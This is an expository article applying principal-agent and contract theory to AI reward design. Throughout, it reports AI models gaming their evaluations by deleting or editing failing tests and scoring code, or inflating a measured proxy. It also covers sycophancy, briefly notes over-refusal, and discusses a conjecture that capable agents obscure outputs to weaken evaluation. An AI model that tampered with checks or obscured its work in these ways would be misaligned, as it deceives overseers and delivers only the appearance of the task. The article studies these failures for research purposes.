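# Principal-agent models of reward design for AI agents: how imperfect proxies limit what a designer can elicit

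## The principal-agent problem and reward design for AI

Reward design means choosing what an AI system is rewarded for. Designers can rarely reward exactly what they want, so they reward something that usually goes with it, such as passed tests, user approval or points in a game. Economists study a similar problem in employment. They use principal-agent theory to analyze what one party can get another to do when it cannot fully observe the work, and some computer scientists now use the theory's models to work out what a given reward can and cannot elicit from an AI system.

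A designer who wants working code may score a model on whether its code passes a set of automated tests. The model can earn the reward by solving the problem, but if it can reach the test files, it can also earn it by deleting the tests that fail. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini set out to measure this shortcut in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). The evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several leading models had raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) collected many later cases and found no remedy that holds up as models become more capable.

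A model that edits the tests receives the maximum reward as written, so increasing that reward will not help. More generally, the designer needs to know which outputs a reward that depends only on proxies can elicit, and which no such reward can.

### Delegation and hidden action

A principal wants a job done and hands it to an agent, who does the work and bears its cost while the principal gets the benefit. If the principal could watch and judge every step, they could pay for the right steps. Usually they cannot, which economists call hidden action or moral hazard. The principal then pays based on something they can observe, a performance measure, and the contract is the rule that turns the measure into pay. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) sets out the usual order of events. The principal offers a contract, and the agent accepts or refuses it. If the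 agent accepts, they take a costly action that the principal cannot see. The outcome depends on that action and partly on chance, and the principal pays what the contract specifies for that outcome.

Their opening example is a website owner who hires a freelancer. Invented numbers can show what hidden action costs the owner. Suppose careful work takes effort that the freelancer values at 60 and produces a successful site 80% of the time, while careless work takes no effort and succeeds 20% of the time. A success is worth 300 to the owner. If the owner pays a flat fee, the freelancer works carelessly, because the fee is the same either way. The smallest bonus for success that makes careful work worthwhile is 100. With that bonus, the freelancer expects 80 from careful work, which leaves 20 after subtracting the effort, the same as careless work would bring. The owner therefore pays 80 on average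 for careful work, 20 more than if the owner could observe the work and pay for it directly.

That price arises because payments go only from owner to freelancer, a condition called limited liability. Without it, the owner could sell the project to the freelancer, who would pay 180 up front, keep the whole 300 if the site succeeded, and so have every reason to work carefully. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes this solution, which requires that the agent have the money and not mind the risk. Most people do mind risk, so an employer who ties pay to an uncertain outcome has to compensate the worker for bearing it. Much of the classical theory concerns how to trade incentives off against insurance.

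### The same parts in training and in prompting

Each part of the employment story has a counterpart in AI.

| Employment | Training a model | Prompting a model |
|---|---|---|
| Principal: the employer | The developer | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Agent: the worker | The model in training | The finished model |
| Action: the work | The output | The output |
| Performance measure | Features that the score depends on, such as tests passed | Qualities that the prompt names |
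| Contract | The reward function | The goal that the prompt implies |
| Limited working time | Finite computation | Test-time compute |

Principal-agent models apply most directly to training by reinforcement learning, in which an AI model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and the procedure adjusts the AI model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, map this process onto the principal-agent model. The performance measure is the developer's evaluation, which may use human ratings, rule-based checks or a reward model (a network trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs). The AI model divides a finite computation budget among the qualities of its output, much as an employee divides a working week.

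The reward function then serves as an incomplete contract. A complete one, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. For a language model, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) translates this into a correct reward for every pair of input and output. Nobody can write such a contract, because designers fail to foresee cases, run out of time and money for engineering, and care about some things that no known technique can turn into a score. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. Points were an accurate reward for the kind of racing the designers had in mind, but the system learned to circle among the point-scoring targets and never finish the race.

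Prompting fits the scheme more loosely, since nobody computes a score. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, treat the prompt as if it contained a reward function. A model asked for economics papers acts as though it were picking the list that best fits that description. Its budget is test-time compute, the computation it may spend on the answer. The implied reward is coarse, meaning that it gives some different outputs the same value. They attribute this to people leaving requirements out of their prompts and to models sometimes treating different wordings as the same request.

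The term "hidden action" also needs some adjustment here, because a developer can record every word and command a model produces, but judging them all is harder. METR found that telling a clever optimisation from a cheat often takes specialist knowledge and a careful reading of the code. The contract theory term "non-contractible" fits better because it covers anything that a contract's enforcer cannot observe or cannot verify at reasonable cost, and verification is usually the obstacle with AI outputs.

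Within its budget, the agent chooses the output *x* that maximises *R*(*F*(*x*)), where *F*(*x*) is the output's measured features and *R* is the reward function. The designer cares about *V*(*x*), which can depend on parts of *x* that *F* leaves out. Because the designer chooses *R* only for the behaviour it produces, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) treats reward design as a two-level problem, in which the designer chooses a reward at the outer level and the systems in training respond to it at the inner level. An output is elicitable if it is optimal for the agent under at least one reward function that the designer can write. A constant reward would make every output optimal and therefore elicitable, so the models require the reward to rise with at least one feature.

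### How a model differs from an employee

An employer pays someone who already has aims, whereas the designer of an AI system writes, or at least shapes, the system's aims. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes that there is no inherent conflict of interest between a person and an AI agent, because the agent has no values until someone programs them. On this account, conflict arises when the designer specifies the objective incompletely. This oversimplifies the case of language models, which pick up dispositions from text before they receive any reward.

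Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentive design carries over to AI agents at all, because they lack self-interest. Profit shares and fines work on people because people want money, and AI agents by default do not. Kolt is right about money, but a reward function does for a model in training roughly what pay does for a worker, so the problem of designing incentives remains.

An AI agent also cannot refuse the job. In the employment models, the contract must leave the agent at least as well off as it would be if it turned the job down. Economists call this the participation constraint, and it sets a minimum for the principal's payment. An AI agent has no outside offer. A designer can let it decline tasks, which sometimes helps. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that letting models bail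 out of tasks they could not complete cut cheating substantially but did not end it. However, this option is only another feature of the task and gives the model no bargaining power.

The objective in standard training is also not risk-averse. It is to maximize expected reward, so a certain 50 points counts the same as a 50% chance of 100 points and otherwise none. A noisy reward can slow learning, but the designer does not have to compensate the agent for the noise.

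Without these three things, most of the freelancer example no longer applies. If a model that can do either kind of work replaces the freelancer and is rewarded for success, the owner gets careful work without paying the extra 20, because reward points cost the owner nothing.

Now suppose that the owner judges success by counting sign-ups, and that the model can also run a script that fills the site with fake ones. The count registers a success 95% of the time with the script, 80% with careful work and 20% with careless work. If the reward gives more points for a counted success than for a failure, the script earns the most on average; if it gives fewer, careless work does. Careful work lies between the two, so no reward based on the count alone makes it the model's best choice, except a flat reward, which makes all three options equal. Increasing the number of points at stake doesn't change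 this. The part of the economic problem that remains is that the designer can give any number of points, but only for what the measure registers.

An employer can rely on a worker's sense of what the job is, but the formal models in this literature give an AI agent no such sense unless someone adds it. Human contracts also have gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that law and custom fill many of them with unwritten terms. METR offered people money for high scores on its tasks and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the AI models did. The comparison is imperfect because these people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which they used on rare occasions.

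### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops tracking its purpose once people make it a target. For example, sign-ups are a fair guide to a website's success until someone is rewarded for increasing them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the law with principal-agent models because both describe how work on a measurable proxy can stop serving the goal behind it. A later section covers the four variants of the law that researchers distinguish.

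Reward hacking means scoring highly on the specified reward while failing at what the designer wanted. Some writers use the term only for behavior during training and call the same behavior in a finished model "specification gaming". Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define specification gaming as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on an evaluation. Many others, including METR, use "reward hacking" for both, as do the following sections.

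Both definitions refer to what someone wanted, so researchers cannot detect a hack from the score alone. They need a second measure that the model is not working towards. *Countdown-Code* is a small test environment built for this, in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. The proxy is whether the check passes, the true reward is whether the mathematics is right, and the experimenters can observe both. A second measure is harder to obtain in ordinary programming tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared three candidate measures and found that a language model acting as judge detected clear cases very well, while extra hidden tests added little.

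### Why a wanted output may be missing

When an AI agent doesn't do what its designer asked for, the cause may be the reward, the model's abilities or the training. Any of these can produce the same symptom, but each needs a different fix.

The reward is at fault when the model could produce the output but no available reward favours it. In one of their coding tasks, for example, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. A correct program fails that test, while a program that solves the problem properly except where the faulty test applies passes them all. If the reward depends only on the number of tests passed and increases with it, the correct program can never earn the highest reward. The designer needs a better measure, either a corrected test or another kind of check.

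In other cases the model cannot produce the output. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan distinguish this from the limits of the reward by giving each model a feasible set, the outputs it is capable of producing. They point to evidence that some qualities occur together. For example, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. If a model cannot refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, rewarding it for doing so will not help, and the designer needs a more capable model or some way of combining several outputs.

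Kolt thinks that failures of this sort are typical of AI agents, and that these agents more often lack competence than motivation. Kolt's example is a customer service system that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation. This account fits such errors but fits test tampering poorly. After OpenAI's o3 had produced a plan to cheat on one programming task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intention, and it answered no each time. However, a model may cheat because it cannot solve the problem honestly, in which case both its abilities and the reward are at fault.

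Finally, training may fail to produce the right output even when the reward favours it and the model is capable of it. A reward can only reinforce what the model tries, so an excellent output that never occurs during training is never reinforced. Learned behaviour can also persist where it is no longer rewarded. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, and attributes their cheating there to habits learned where cheating was rewarded. The formal models exclude these problems by assuming that the agent picks the highest-scoring output available. Wang and Huang defend a weaker assumption, which requires only that the model behave as if it were maximising some such objective, not that it calculate anything. How far trained systems meet even that standard is disputed, and a later section reviews the evidence.

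## Rewarding several tasks through an incomplete measure

The freelancer in the earlier example had a single task, done carefully or carelessly. Most work has several parts, and a measure usually captures some of them better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard economic model of this situation. It opens with a dispute over whether to tie teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The model gives conditions under which the opponents are right.

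### When a bonus does harm

Suppose a teacher divides effort between tested and untested skills, and the school observes only the test results. More work on one makes work on the other more tiring. Even without a bonus, the teacher does some of both, because people enjoy work up to a point. Models with only one task can ignore this unpaid effort, but it matters a great deal with two tasks, because a bonus for test results can reduce the effort the teacher would otherwise put into untested skills.

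A bonus for test results raises effort on the tested skills. The teacher then cuts back on the untested ones, which have become more tiring and still earn nothing. If the test measures its own skills without error, the best bonus per unit of tested work is

*V*₁ − *d* × *V*₂

where *V*₁ is the value of another unit of tested work, *V*₂ is the value of another unit of untested work, and *d* is the amount of untested work that each extra unit of tested work displaces. If an hour on tested skills displaces half an hour on equally valuable untested ones, the bonus should be half of what the tested hour is worth. If it displaces a full hour, the bonus should be zero, however reliable the test. If the tasks help each other, *d* is negative and the school should pay more than the tested work is worth on its own. Random error in the test lowers the best bonus further when the teacher dislikes risk.

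Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case in which even a tiny bonus makes the job worthless. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and without care the job has no value. The builder is content to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix of speed and care and get it. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put every hour into speed. A penalty for punctuality fails too, because the builder then puts no effort into finishing on time. The flat fee is therefore the best linear contract, even when the builder is indifferent to risk.

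This result holds only if the builder will follow the homeowner's wishes even when pay doesn't depend on performance. A language model may have a similar disposition from its earlier training, and a weak reward would leave it mostly intact. A network with random starting weights has no such disposition, and a flat reward would teach it nothing. KL penalties, which a later section covers, work somewhat like weak incentives because they reduce a model's reward as it moves away from its earlier behaviour.

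Employers can also forbid competing activities instead of paying more for the neglected one. Or they can split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person under strong incentives and the rest to another under weak ones. Splitting helps less when the neglected part is a quality of the same output. For example, a designer can't assign a program's correctness to one model and its readability to another, because both depend on the same lines of code.

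Two papers on executive pay, *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) and *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), conclude that a firm may do best by choosing a manager biased towards the goal it measures badly. The firm can then reward the well-measured goal strongly and rely on the manager's own preferences to protect the other. This could explain why some companies with social aims hire executives who share those aims but tie little of their pay to achieving them.

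Some evidence suggests that real employers behave as the 1991 model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms that either employed their own salespeople or used independent agents on commission. Difficulty in measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own. They also point to fast-food chains, where franchise owners keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus. They argue that a franchise owner also bears the long-run effects on the restaurant's value, while a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect them.

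Strong incentives work when the measure captures nearly everything that matters. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, mentions a car windshield installer that raised its output by switching from salaries to payment per windshield. At Sears, by contrast, mechanics earned commission on the repairs customers authorised, and they persuaded customers to authorise unnecessary ones.

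### A linear model of the loss

A simpler model shows how much a principal loses by using a poor measure. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit it to a 1994 paper by Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie. The agent chooses a list of efforts *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂). The lists *f* and *g* give the effect of each effort on the principal's value and on the measure. The value is *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and the measure is *g*·*a* = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. The agent's cost of effort is ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²), and the principal pays a salary plus *b* for each unit measured. Chance may affect both the value and the measure, but it averages out for an agent who is indifferent to risk.

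The agent maximises *b*(*g*·*a*) − ½|*a*|². For each task, another unit of effort brings in *bg*ᵢ and costs *a*ᵢ, so the agent stops where the two are equal:

*a* = *bg*

Effort therefore always points in the direction of *g*. The principal's choice of *b* determines how far it goes but cannot turn it. Substituting *a* = *bg* into the surplus, which is the value minus the cost of effort, gives *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|². This is largest when

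*b* = *f*·*g* / |*g*|²

and the surplus is then (*f*·*g*)² / 2|*g*|². If the principal could dictate the efforts directly, the best choice would be *a* = *f*, with a surplus of ½|*f*|². Economists call this the first best. Dividing one surplus by the other gives (*f*·*g*)² / |*f*|²|*g*|², which is the squared cosine of the angle between *f* and *g*. A measure that points the same way as the value loses nothing, and one at right angles to it loses everything.

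The table shows four measures for a principal who values both tasks equally, so that *f* = (1,1) and the first-best surplus is 1.

| Measure *g* | Best *b* | Efforts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | ½ | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1,2) | 0.6 | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.9 |
| (1,0) | 1 | (1, 0) | ½ |
| (1,−1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

With *g* = (2,2), the measure overstates both tasks by a factor of two, and halving the rate corrects for this exactly. With *g* = (1,0), the measure omits the second task, so the agent does the right amount of the first task and none of the second, and half the surplus is lost. A higher rate would only make the agent do too much of the first task.

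With *g* = (1,−1), effort on the second task lowers the score. Suppose a helpline counts calls completed, and patient explanation makes calls longer. An agent paid at rate *b* chooses (*b*, −*b*), adding *b* to the value through quick work and subtracting *b* by rushing callers. The total value is zero and the effort costs *b*², so the principal should set *b* to zero. This assumes that negative effort is harm the agent can actually do. If effort on the second task could not fall below zero, the agent would choose (*b*, 0), and the measure would be as useful as (1,0).

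Unlike in the teacher model, the tasks here do not compete for the agent's effort. Under *g* = (1,0), the agent puts no effort into the second task because nothing rewards it, and the bonus for the first task does not draw effort away from it. Gibbons warns that this simplification leaves out a potentially important case.

The model also treats effort as a real cost. An AI agent needs no pay, so that cost has to stand for something the designer cares about, such as computation. A designer who didn't care about the cost would raise *b* without limit whenever *f*·*g* was positive.

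### Distortion, noise and correlation

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe related work from the same period by the economist George Baker, published in 1992. In their description, the agent knows more than the principal about the circumstances of each decision, and the measure gives some circumstances the wrong weight. They show that this is mathematically the same as having several tasks, one for each circumstance. The equivalence is useful for AI because a model responds to many kinds of input. A reward that is accurate for most questions but scores confident answers about medicine too highly in effect gives one task the wrong weight.

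*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion, which corresponds to the angle between *f* and *g*, and its risk, which concerns the noise in the measure. In *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006), the surplus is the first-best surplus multiplied by the squared cosine of this angle and by a second factor that falls as noise and risk aversion rise. Standard training is not risk-averse, so for an AI model the second factor is 1 and only distortion reduces the surplus.

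A measure can closely track the true value in past data and still be a poor basis for rewards, a point Gibbons credits to Baker. A firm's earnings and its share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both, yet a manager paid on earnings may still neglect the long run. For an extreme case, suppose that busy days at the helpline add the same random amount to both the number of calls completed and the true value, and that agents behave the same way every day. The two are then perfectly correlated, but paying for completed calls is still worthless. For the same reason, a reward model's agreement with human judgements on existing answers is weak evidence of what it will elicit once a model is trained to maximise its reward.

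The cosine formula holds only when the tasks are equally hard for the agent and work on one doesn't make the other easier or harder. Budde gives an example in which the principal values only the first task but the measure counts both equally, so that *f* = (1,0) and *g* = (1,1). Under the original formula, half the surplus remains. But if work on each task makes the other easier, the best plan already includes some of the second task, and three quarters of the surplus remains. Redefining the tasks restores the cosine formula, though the new tasks may include negative amounts of the old ones and be hard to interpret. In general, the loss depends on what the agent finds easy as well as on the measure.

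### The application to AI evaluation

Wang and Huang apply this theory to AI and conclude that reward hacking is an equilibrium under any finite evaluation. Their model replaces the cost of effort with a fixed budget, an assumption that matters again in the next section. They begin with four axioms, which they think no alignment researcher could deny:

1. An output has at least two qualities.
2. The evaluation reduces those *N* qualities to a smaller number, *K*.
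3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's total effort is limited.

Effort on a quality improves it with diminishing returns. The principal values quality *i* with a positive weight *w*ᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it with a positive weight *r*ᵢ if it is one of the *K* scored qualities. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

- for a scored quality, λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ
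- for an unscored quality, (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The rest comes from the principal's own aims, which the agent has absorbed to some degree. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing a model's behaviour when it is being evaluated with its behaviour when it is not.

Suppose it matters equally that code works and that it is readable, but the evaluation scores only whether it works, with *r* = 1 and λ = ½. The effective weights are then 1 for working code and ½ for readability. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the best division of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights, so working code gets 80% of the effort and readability 20%, instead of half each.

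Proposition 1 generalises this example. Unscored qualities get no more effort than in the first best, and usually less, and the principal ends up with less value. The ratio of effective to true weight is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one. An agent dividing a budget well equalises the weighted return on the last unit of effort across all the qualities. Suppose an unscored quality kept its first-best effort. Every scored quality has gained weight relative to it, so each would need more than its first-best effort to equalise the returns, and the total would exceed the budget. The unscored quality must therefore lose effort.

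Given the effective weights, this reasoning is sound whenever every quality gets some effort, but it can fail when the best plan gives a quality no effort. Suppose the scored quality has ten times the true weight of the unscored one, the budget is 1, and each quality grows with the logarithm of 1 plus the effort spent on it. The principal wants all the effort on the scored quality, and the agent puts it there, so nothing is lost. Wang and Huang suggest that such cases only strengthen their conclusion, but it is false here.

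### Does a single score always lose something?

The second axiom is meant to cover every possible evaluation, including one that gives a single score equal to the true value of the output. This evaluation satisfies the axiom because it reduces many qualities to one number, yet an agent that maximises the score chooses the first best. The same is true in the linear model when *g* = *f*, where one measure covers two tasks without loss.

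The distortion in Proposition 1 comes from the formula for the effective weights, which assumes that some qualities have no effect on the evaluation. The axiom alone does not imply this. Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one evaluator could judge everything at once. They reply that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. But if that direction matches the principal's weights, small changes in the other directions don't affect the true value either, so there is no need to control them.

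No real score equals the true value, so some distortion is likely. The amount of distortion depends on which qualities the score misses or misweights, and we can't tell this by counting the evaluator's outputs. With square-root returns, the agent achieves exactly the first-best value multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the true and effective weights. The cosine is not squared here because the budget is fixed and no cost of effort is subtracted. In the example of working and readable code, the cosine is about 0.95, so an unscored quality that matters as much as the scored one reduces the value by about 5%.

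### The distortion index

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index and propose using it to find a model's weak points before release. A developer would list the qualities that matter, ask experts or users how much each is worth, calculate how strongly the reward model responds to each, and rank the results. In their account of sycophancy, human raters have trouble telling a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasant but wrong one. The reward model then gives too much weight to pleasing the user, so that quality has a high index.

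Corollary 1 interprets the index, assuming that all the qualities respond to effort in the same way. Part (b) wrongly states that a scored quality with an index above 1 gets more effort than in the first best. A counterexample has three equally valuable qualities, and the evaluation scores two of them, with reward weights of 10 and 1.1. The figures below use λ = ½ and square-root returns.

| Quality | True weight | Effective weight | Index | Share of effort | First-best share |
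|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, scored | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 95.7% | 33.3% |
| Second, scored | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| Third, unscored | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 33.3% |

The second quality has an index of 1.05 and loses nearly all its effort, because so much of the shared budget goes to the first. The claim in part (c), that an index below 1 means too little effort, also fails. If the evaluation scores one of two equally valuable qualities with a reward weight of 0.9, that quality has an index of 0.95 but gets 78% of the effort instead of half.

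The claim in part (a) that a quality with a higher index gets more effort holds when the true weights are equal. When they differ, a very valuable quality can get most of the effort despite a low index. Suppose an unscored quality has a true weight of 10, and a scored one has a true weight of 1 and a reward weight of 2. With λ = ½, their indices are 0.5 and 1.5. The unscored quality gets 92% of the effort, compared with 99% in the first best.

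The index can be corrected by comparing it with a single cutoff, which is rarely 1. As long as every quality gets some effort, qualities with an index above the cutoff get more than their first-best effort, and those below it get less. The cutoff depends on all the weights together, and in the three-quality example it is about 3.2. Unless all the indices are equal, the quality with the highest index is therefore overprovided and the one with the lowest is underprovided. Any quality in between has to be compared with the cutoff, which a developer cannot find without knowing all the weights and how each quality responds to effort.

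The index is hard to calculate for a real reward model. Wang and Huang point out that many reward models are differentiable, meaning that software can calculate how the score changes with the input. However, the input is text, and nobody has a way to change a text's accuracy without changing anything else. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, offers a practical substitute. It takes a list of qualities and a set of test probes, estimates how well the probes cover each quality, and reports the shortfall as a distortion index. A high value on this index means that the evaluation hardly measures a quality, while a high value on the original index means that the evaluation rewards it too much, so the two are not comparable.

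Nadaf also found that estimates of how much each internal component of a reward model adds to the score did not predict the effect of changing that component. This held for both reward models in the study, over roughly 695 pairs of answers each. Although the result concerns parts of a network rather than qualities of an answer, it is a reason to estimate reward weights by altering answers and rescoring them.

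### Neglect and tampering

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several mechanisms that people call reward hacking, including exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the software that runs the tests, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. It warns against combining them into one rate. Accounts like Wang and Huang's explain the last of these without assuming that the agent has any ill intent.

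They explain tampering less well. Every activity in the model has a positive true weight, so the model cannot represent one that raises the score but is worthless or harmful to the principal. Even their example of padded answers doesn't fit if the principal prefers short answers, because extra length then has a negative weight.

In the linear model, let the first task be solving a programming problem and the second editing its tests. The principal values only the first, but the measure counts both equally, so *f* = (1,0) and *g* = (1,1). The best reward rate is ½, the agent divides its effort equally between the tasks, and half the first-best surplus is lost. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that this sort of manipulation can justify weak incentives even when the measure has no noise, because a stronger reward increases the manipulation along with the real work.

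### What happens as agents get more tools

A fifth axiom extends the model to agents that use tools such as web browsers and databases. Each tool adds a quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the right result from one to the other. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang argue that no developer's evaluation budget grows that fast, so the share of qualities that the evaluation covers falls towards zero.

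Suppose, for example, that a fifth of all pairs of tools interact and a developer can run two checks per tool. Ten tools have 19 qualities to check, one for each tool and one for each interacting pair, so 20 checks are enough. A hundred tools have 1,090 qualities, and 200 checks cover only 18% of them.

The arithmetic is correct if each check covers one quality, but a check often covers more than one. If an agent books a trip using five tools, a single test of whether the tickets are valid and the dates match will fail when any of several interactions goes wrong. The test may not show which interaction failed, but including it in the reward gives the agent a reason to get them all right.

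Wang and Huang then claim that as coverage shrinks, distortion must grow past the level of any system with a given coverage. They rely on Proposition 1, but it shows only that some distortion exists at each level of coverage. In their own model, distortion can fall as coverage shrinks. Suppose that all qualities have a true weight of 1, that scored qualities also have a reward weight of 1, that λ is ½ and that returns follow the square root. The principal loses 5.7% of the first-best value when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, but only about 0.5% when it covers 1%. This is because the agent partly shares the principal's aims, and when so little is scored, it acts almost entirely on those aims.

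The claim does hold if the total reward weight instead stays the same and is concentrated on the qualities the evaluation still covers. The loss then rises from 18% at one-third coverage to 80% at 1%. The effect of adding tools therefore depends on whether the reward for the scored qualities becomes stronger as their share shrinks, which the axioms do not determine.

The same example counts against Corollary 2, which states that lower coverage does more damage the more the evaluation drives the agent. Wang and Huang offer an intuition for the corollary but no proof. Coverage makes no difference when λ is 0, because the agent shares the principal's objective. But when λ is ½ and the reward weights stay at 1, cutting coverage from a third to 1% reduces the loss.

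A developer could test Wang and Huang's main prediction about tools by giving the same model different numbers of tools and checking whether the qualities left out of the evaluation get worse as the number rises. They propose such experiments but did not run any.

### Weakening the evaluation itself

So far the agent has taken the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime and contrast it with a Campbell regime, in which the agent spends part of its effort making its outputs harder to assess. They conjecture that an agent moves to the Campbell regime once its capability passes a threshold. A weak agent gains more from improving its output than from obscuring it. As its budget grows, each further improvement is worth less, and at some point the agent gains more from obscuring the output, even if its goals stay the same.

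Wang and Huang conjecture this but acknowledge that they have not proved it. Their partial argument suggests that the two returns cross at some level of capability. There is a single threshold only if they cross once, and whether they do would depend on how effective the obscuring is and how much the agent gains from it. Wang and Huang also conjecture that just above the threshold, a more capable agent might leave the principal worse off, because the damage to the evaluation could outweigh the better work.

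## A grading scheme that can or cannot make students study

The linear pay model shows how much value a principal loses by using a distorted measure. Designers often have a more basic question: would any reward on the available features produce the wanted behaviour at all? Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, answer it for an agent with a fixed amount of effort. They were writing about schools, lenders and review sites, but Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan later based their account of prompting on the same model. Unlike Wang and Huang's model, Kleinberg and Raghavan's allows for actions that raise the score but are worth nothing to the principal.

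### Actions, features and weights

The main example is a course with a test and homework. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees only the two marks. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying raises only the homework mark.

In general, the agent divides a budget *B* among *m* actions and puts effort *x*ⱼ into action *j*. The principal observes features of the form

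*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(α₁ᵢ*x*₁ + α₂ᵢ*x*₂ + … + αₘᵢ*x*ₘ)

The nonnegative weight αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of effort on action *j* contributes to feature *i*. The function *f*ᵢ turns the total contribution into the observed feature. This function is increasing, possibly with diminishing returns.

The agent chooses its efforts to maximise a reward that depends only on the features. Kleinberg and Raghavan require the reward to be monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the reward and there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise it. The simplest kind is a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds the results.

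### The classroom in numbers

Suppose marks rise in proportion to effort. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. The table shows what an hour of each action adds to the final grade.

| Test's share of the grade | Cheating | Studying | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
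| 0% | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Studying is best whenever the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade. There are faster ways to raise each mark, but studying raises both at once. In another of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, a review site ranks restaurants by their ratings and number of visitors. A restaurant can buy fake reviews or fake visits, but better food improves both figures, so a ranking that balances the two gives it more reason to cook well.

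Now suppose that an hour of studying adds only 1 to each mark. It then adds 1 to the grade however the teacher splits the weight, while at least one of cheating and copying would add 1.5 or more in the same time. More elaborate monotone rewards fail too, because the student can match an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and use the other 20 minutes to push the marks higher.

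At the break-even point of 1.5 per mark, half an hour each of cheating and copying produces the same marks as an hour of studying. No grading scheme can distinguish the two because the teacher sees the same marks either way.

### Searching for a profitable swap

Kleinberg and Raghavan define the substitutability of an action as the least effort that can replace one unit of it without lowering any feature. If *y*ₖ is the replacement effort on action *k*, the substitutability of action *j* is

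κⱼ = the minimum of *y*₁ + … + *y*ₘ, subject to α₁ᵢ*y*₁ + … + αₘᵢ*y*ₘ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature *i*, with every *y*ₖ ≥ 0

This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Its value is never above 1, because an hour of any action can replace itself. When an hour of studying adds 1 to each mark, κ is ⅔, because 40 minutes split between cheating and copying can match it. When an hour of studying adds 2 to each mark, cheating and copying would take 80 minutes in total, so no replacement is faster than studying itself and κ is 1.

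If κⱼ is below 1, no monotone reward can get the agent to put any effort into action *j*. For any plan that includes *j*, the agent can make the swap without lowering any feature and use the freed effort to raise the reward, so the original plan was not the best one. This half of the proof requires only that the functions *f*ᵢ are increasing, whatever their shape.

The other half has to produce a working reward whenever κⱼ equals 1. Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual here looks for prices on contributions to each feature. It maximises what an hour of the wanted action earns, on condition that no action earns more than 1. For the original classroom, with prices *p* for the test and *q* for the homework, the problem is to

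maximise 2*p* + 2*q*, subject to 3*p* ≤ 1, 3*q* ≤ 1 and 2*p* + 2*q* ≤ 1

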